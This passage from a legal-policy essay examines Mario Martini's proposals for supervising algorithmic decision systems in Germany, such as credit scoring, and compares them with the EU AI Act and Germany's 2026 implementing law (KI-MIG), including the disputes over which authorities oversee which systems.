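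To find the cause of an anomaly, the supervisory authority has to examine how the system works internally. Martini would oblige operators to provide an interface through which the authority can test the system actually in use at any time. The authority should also be able to see the code, the learning mechanism, the underlying data and the results. He considers this access especially important for credit agencies, because outsiders can hardly prove that a formula disadvantages a group. The OpenSCHUFA campaign asked people to donate their credit data for this purpose, but the data were too few and too uniform.

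Companies object that such access would expose their trade secrets. Martini replies that the authority, or a court sitting in camera, can examine the material without passing it on. The *AI Now Report 2018* by Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, which he cites, goes further than he does and calls on companies to waive trade secrecy for algorithmic systems so that outsiders can examine them.

Martini would not give consumer associations direct access, but they could compel the authority to run a test if they presented signs of unlawful practice and showed that they could not otherwise do their job. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the authority has the staff to run the tests.

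Testing also has technical limits. Martini cites Schweighofer and Sorge's warning that a single striking result may not reflect a real fault in the system, and that common testing standards did not yet exist. Too many tests could also slow a system down or make it unstable, so he would allow a cap on the number of tests.

Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a provider's documentation and data sets, where appropriate through a technical interface. They can demand the source code only if they need it and other tests have proved insufficient. This limit protects trade secrets much as Martini intended, but the article does not require every provider to keep a permanent connection to the running system.

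### Reasons, proof and liability

Suppose a landlord rejects someone because of the new score. Martini imagined a "digital package leaflet", like the one in a box of medicine, that would explain in simple terms the comparison group, the criteria and the principles behind the individual result.

This would be a considerable change, because private parties in Germany do not normally have to justify their choice of contract partner. Martini defends the exception by arguing that software makes different and sometimes surprising mistakes, and treats correlation as cause. He would limit it to sensitive decisions where such errors are a real danger. The explanation should not disclose source code or personal data about the comparison group.

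Neural networks are the hardest case. Martini answers that what is technically difficult need not be legally impossible, and points to early research that traced how networks reach their results. His answer offers little help to a company that cannot explain its system today. If the law required an explanation, it would in effect ban such systems from sensitive fields, and Martini does not say whether he would accept this. Saying how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, would lessen the problem. Our agency could tell the applicant that the score would have been high enough with two fewer moves, without describing every connection in the network.

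Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to most uses in Annex III, even if the decision is not fully automated. But the person must request the explanation from the deployer that made the decision, and a landlord who only buys a score from the agency may not count as a deployer.

An applicant who sues must normally prove a breach, fault and causation, but the evidence for all three is hidden in the operator's system. Martini would ease this burden, as the law already does for some claims against doctors and manufacturers. The applicant would need to present facts, perhaps from an official test, that make it more likely than not that the software used an impermissible criterion. The operator could respond with its logs or prove that it had supervised the system properly.

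Martini would reserve strict liability, which requires no fault, for applications that threaten especially serious harm, above all to life and health, because software in general is not dangerous in the way cars are. In 2017 he combined strict liability with compulsory insurance, so that someone injured by a care robot would not be left with a claim against a bankrupt company.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in a way similar to Martini's proposal. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

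The revised Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and eases the burden of proof. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it may help someone injured by a care robot but not the rejected tenant. The tenant can rely on the AGG, which shifts the burden of proof once there is evidence suggesting discrimination, but only in the situations and for the characteristics it covers.

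### Associations, competitors and a code

Because few people sue over a small loss, Martini wants consumer associations to be able to take action against unlawful algorithms without waiting for an individual claimant. He would give this right only to vetted, registered, non-profit associations. Competitors could also send formal warnings, with a cap on the costs they may claim so that lawyers do not turn the warnings into a business. A state-supported arbitration body would offer consumers a cheaper route than the courts. The EU's directive on representative actions, which lets qualified associations sue over infringements that harm consumers collectively, has since been extended to cover the AI Act.

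Martini's last tool is a code of conduct. He distrusts purely voluntary codes and cites Facebook's handling of racist and defamatory posts as self-regulation that achieved little. His "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex" is modelled on German company law, which requires listed companies to declare every year whether they comply with a corporate governance code and to explain any departures. A commission with members from business, consumer groups, research and government would write the codex's recommendations.

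The credit agency in our example could therefore reject a recommendation to leave out people's house moves, but would have to explain publicly why. A false declaration could lead to a fine. The code would work best where customers can switch to another company, which people scored by SCHUFA cannot do. Martini also concludes that Germany could not introduce the code alone, because the GDPR does not provide for this form of self-regulation.

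### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but *The EU AI Act* (2026), from Data Protection Report, noted that the authorities can use these powers in practice only once member states have set them up.

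People will probably not be able to rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. Article 86 itself has not been postponed, but the right depends on the high-risk classification, which is in the postponed part of the Act.

The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and late preparations in the member states, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also extended simpler quality management from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, and extended the simplified form for technical documentation to companies slightly above that size. This supports Martini's warning about costs, although he wanted relief to depend on the danger of the software as well as the size of the company.

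A transitional rule could matter more to our agency than the new dates. If the agency puts the formula into service before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, it can keep using the formula without meeting the new requirements.

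## Deciding who supervises

The checks Martini proposes need an authority whose staff can carry them out. When he wrote, several German regulators dealt with software. The Federal Cartel Office looked at competition, the financial supervisor BaFin at algorithmic trading, the state media authorities at the media, and the data protection authorities at personal data. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency dealt with unequal treatment.

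Our fictional credit agency could easily have escaped effective supervision by the existing authorities. If its new formula disadvantaged an ethnic minority, the data protection authority could examine the use of the data but, on Martini's account, lacked expertise in discrimination law. The Anti-Discrimination Agency had that expertise but could not examine the use of the data. BaFin perhaps had the broadest experience of supervising algorithms, but its task was to protect trading systems, not privacy.

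### One authority for all algorithms?

Martini rejects the obvious remedy, a single federal authority, for three reasons, though he sees its appeal. A central body could quickly build up technical expertise and keep it in one place. Otherwise a dozen regulators would compete for the same few specialists.

Supervising algorithms involves competition, data protection, financial and discrimination law. An algorithm authority would need deep knowledge of all these fields, which the existing regulators already have between them.

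His second reason is the federal system. Under Articles 83 and following of the Basic Law, the states normally execute federal law, and the federal government has few enforcement powers. It has none over state laws, such as the data protection acts that apply to state and local authorities.

Article 52 of the GDPR guarantees the independence of the data protection authorities. Germany cannot take data protection supervision away from them on its own.

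These are good reasons not to have one authority supervise everything, but they are weaker when the authority would supervise only private companies. Martini noted in a footnote that federal law could put the Federal Data Protection Commissioner in charge of supervising companies' data protection, because the federal parliament can legislate on economic matters. The commissioner is also independent, so this would respect EU law. A central authority could also hire lawyers from each field. The constitution therefore left more room for central supervision of a credit agency than Martini suggested when he concluded that the specialised regulators would keep their tasks for the foreseeable future.

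### A support unit for the existing regulators

Martini's alternative is a federal support unit that would employ the technical specialists. Existing regulators would keep their legal powers and call on the unit for help.

In our example, a data protection authority receives complaints about the credit agency's formula and asks the unit to investigate. The unit tests the software and reports that frequent moves act as a proxy for ethnic origin. The authority then decides whether this breaks the law and what the credit agency must change. In a difficult case, the unit could send specialists to work with the authority's staff. The unit could also help develop test methods and turn legal requirements into technical standards, so that each regulator would not have to create its own.

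Martini finds the legal basis for the agency in Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, which lets the federal government set up national authorities in fields where it can legislate. His models are the PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, and the BSI, the federal office for IT security. The PTB is an example of how federal and state authorities can divide the work. It supplies the science of measurement, while state verification offices check petrol pumps and shop scales.

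The unit would provide much of the benefit of a single authority without taking powers from any regulator. But it could not help where a regulator has no powers. The Anti-Discrimination Agency, for example, could advise people and seek a settlement, but could not order a company to change its software, however clear the test results were. A regulator might also fail to ask for help because it did not recognise the problem.

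Martini suggests that the state could also give the unit market-surveillance tools, for example to monitor companies' internal control systems. The unit would then be more than a support service, but he does not explain how its powers would fit with those of the existing regulators.

He also considers giving some of the work to private bodies, in two ways:

- A private testing company could prepare decisions on an authority's instructions, as the institute IQWiG does when it assesses the costs and benefits of medicines. Such a company might find it easier to recruit specialists.
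- A statute could give private bodies public powers to exercise in their own name, as Germany does with notaries and with the TÜV's vehicle inspectors.

Both options raise the problem of trade secrets. IQWiG works mainly from published studies, whereas a software tester would see inside companies' systems. Martini therefore prefers a state unit, but would allow private bodies to take over some tasks, such as certification and audits.

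### Where the "digital agency" comes from

Martini credits the name "digital agency" (*Digitalagentur*) to *Verbraucherrecht 2.0*, a December 2016 report by the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, which advised the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. His own terms are "support unit" and "service unit". He cites the Council's proposal as similar to his own, along with the "agency for ADM systems" (algorithmic decision-making) that Schweighofer and Sorge's team had suggested. The footnote with these citations also refers to pages 271 and 272 of *Blackbox Algorithmus* for the unit, so the book already contained the idea.

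In October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission recommended a national competence centre for algorithmic systems, which would support existing regulators with technical and regulatory expertise. This is essentially Martini's division of labour. Martini sat on the Commission, so its proposal is not independent confirmation of his. Neither proposal was the first of its kind, since the Council's report came earlier.

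### Martini's later case for centralisation

The AI Act required Germany to choose authorities to enforce it. Under Article 70, each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors outside testing bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market. A single authority can do both jobs. The authorities must act independently and have enough money, staff and technical equipment.

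In *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, a 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Martini and Jonas Botta, a legal scholar at the public administration research institute in Speyer, recommended concentrating this supervision as far as possible in one federal authority. They pointed to product safety law, which up to 80 German authorities enforce in different ways, and to the 18 authorities that apply the GDPR. They argued that with a central authority, companies would have one contact, expertise would build up in the authority and in the court that hears cases against it, and Germany could speak with one voice on the EU's AI board.

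Martini and Botta advised against creating a new authority, which might spend the crucial first years organising itself and searching for scarce staff. They ruled out two existing authorities, the Cartel Office and the BSI, because both are subject to ministerial supervision. The Federal Data Protection Commissioner is fully independent, but might face a conflict between protecting personal data and promoting innovation, and the states would still supervise most companies' data protection.

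They therefore chose the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways and has experience with product safety. They wanted it to become a broader digital authority, but only with stronger guarantees of independence.

Martini and Botta found that Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, on which Martini had based the support unit in 2019, was a sufficient basis for central enforcement against private companies. But a federal authority could not supervise the states' own use of AI without a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the federal government and the states. Even a treaty could not create a third level of government between them, because the Basic Law generally forbids such mixed administration.

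Martini changed his emphasis in the study but did not completely reverse his position. In 2019 he was asking who should apply many existing laws to software, whereas the study dealt with the AI Act, a new law that no German regulator yet enforced. He still wanted the other regulators to contribute their expertise through a network, and suggested building on the "digital cluster" that six federal authorities had started in early 2024. But the risk that authorities would apply the same law differently also existed in 2019, and he gave it much more weight five years later.

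### What Germany built

Germany had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 but missed the deadline by almost a year. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the implementing act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (KI-MIG), on 28 July 2026, and it entered into force the next day. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it had become the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the central office for complaints, but its responsibility for market surveillance has large exceptions.

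| AI system | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Most systems of private companies | Federal Network Agency |
| Systems that banks, insurers and other BaFin-supervised firms use for regulated financial business | BaFin |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | The existing product authorities |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, courts and elections | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
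| Systems of state and local authorities | Authorities that state law designates |
| Systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities that state law designates |

Supervision is still the patchwork that Martini described in 2019. The Network Agency covers whatever no other authority does. That would probably include our credit agency, since credit agencies are not on the list of firms assigned to BaFin. A bank that uses the agency's score to decide on loans comes under BaFin. If a city's housing office uses the score, state law determines the supervisor. The data protection authorities remain responsible for the same score under the GDPR.

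The KI-MIG also contains something close to his support unit. Section 5 sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Network Agency. The centre provides expertise on complex decisions when other authorities ask, works towards a uniform interpretation of the law, issues recommendations for testing and can set up a joint committee of federal and state authorities.

Unlike Martini's unit, the centre belongs to an authority that itself enforces the law. Its specialists can therefore learn more easily from real cases, but other regulators may see it as a competitor. The centre's remit is also narrower. It supports authorities in applying the AI Act and in supervising AI in machinery, whereas Martini wanted his unit to help regulators enforce data protection, competition, media and financial law as well. A data protection authority investigating the credit agency under the GDPR is not entitled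 to the centre's help under section 5. Article 77 of the AI Act partly makes up for this, because bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system if its documentation does not settle the matter.

Other parts of the KI-MIG resemble Martini's opinion. Section 11 lets authorities use private helpers for technical work and inspect systems remotely, for instance through programming interfaces. The section gives them a legal basis for some of the access he wanted.

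All this depends on having enough specialists. The government's bill, as the Bundestag published it, estimated the Network Agency's annual staff costs for the new tasks at about €3.7 million. At an assumed €80,000 per post, that would pay for about 46 people, who would have to examine software, handle complaints, advise companies and coordinate other authorities. Pooling expertise makes sense with so few people, but they will probably examine only a small share of systems closely.

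### The dispute with the states and data protection authorities

The government's first draft, from September 2025, went further towards centralisation by letting the Network Agency supervise high-risk AI in state police forces and schools. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of federal and state data protection authorities, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). It argued that the federal government's power over economic law does not extend to a police force that develops or uses software for its own purposes, because policing and schools are matters for the states.

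Hamburg raised a similar constitutional objection, although it expected central supervision to be more efficient. The digital ministers' conference (DMK) had already called for a federal authority to supervise businesses, and cited Martini and Botta's study for the view that extending its supervision to state authorities would need a treaty or a constitutional amendment. The government then changed the draft so that the states would supervise their own bodies.

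The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, wanted the Network Agency to supervise AI in regulated products too, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). Parliament kept the existing product authorities in charge of this supervision. A manufacturer therefore deals with the authority that already knows its medical devices or toys, but different authorities may interpret the same AI rules differently.

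The most persuasive argument for a central authority is that it gives companies and individuals a single point of contact. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who also criticized the draft, told the Science Media Center that he welcomed the attempt to give companies a one-stop shop. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, Bitkom called the final arrangement pragmatic but said the real test would be applying it uniformly across all 16 states. A single contact also helps a rejected tenant, who doesn't have to work out which authority is responsible because the central complaints office forwards complaints to the right one.

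The Network Agency cannot settle disagreements between authorities. Botta (2026) welcomed the agency's role in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, but told parliament that the bill lacked a binding procedure for resolving such disagreements. He suggested borrowing from the GDPR's consistency mechanism, in which a European board can decide disputes. The Datenschutzkonferenz had asked for the data protection authorities to make the final decision on data protection questions. Section 9 of the final act requires the authorities to involve and inform each other, but does not specify whose view prevails.

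### Who supervises the police and the tax office?

The sharpest legal dispute is over who supervises AI in law enforcement, border control, the courts and elections. Article 74(8) of the AI Act assigns these systems to the data protection authorities or to another authority designated under the same conditions of independence. Germany chose the second option and created a three-member chamber within the Network Agency, made up of the agency's president, who chairs it, and the vice-presidents. The law forbids them to take instructions when they act as the chamber.

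The Datenschutzkonferenz argued that this creates duplicate structures, since its members already supervise the same systems under data protection law. They have an obvious interest in keeping the task, but Botta reached the same conclusion even though he and Martini had recommended the Network Agency for AI supervision in general. He thought the chamber violated EU law because it has no budget of its own and the law does not require its members to know data protection law. He also doubted that Article 74(8) allows a country to create a new body for this purpose, but acknowledged that other language versions can be read more broadly.

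Parliament did not remedy the two defects in the chamber's design. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt still has the chamber use the Network Agency's staff and resources, and does not require expertise in data protection. The wider structure is also open to challenge, because legal scholars disagree on whether Article 70 requires every market surveillance authority to be completely independent from government. If it does, as Martini and Botta argue, guaranteeing independence only for the chamber is not enough.

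Tax administration is the clearest example of the problem. If the Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the law, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers. If the two do not agree by the deadline, the ministry, which is responsible for the tax authority, takes over the case. This is hard to reconcile with even a loose definition of independent supervision. The KI-MIG also exempts public bodies from fines, which Botta considers a breach of EU law.

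The government must evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. The main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III begin in December 2027, so this first evaluation will cover less than two months of their enforcement. A second evaluation, due by late July 2029, must take account of the authorities' own assessments of their staff, money and technology, and of how well they work with the competence centre.
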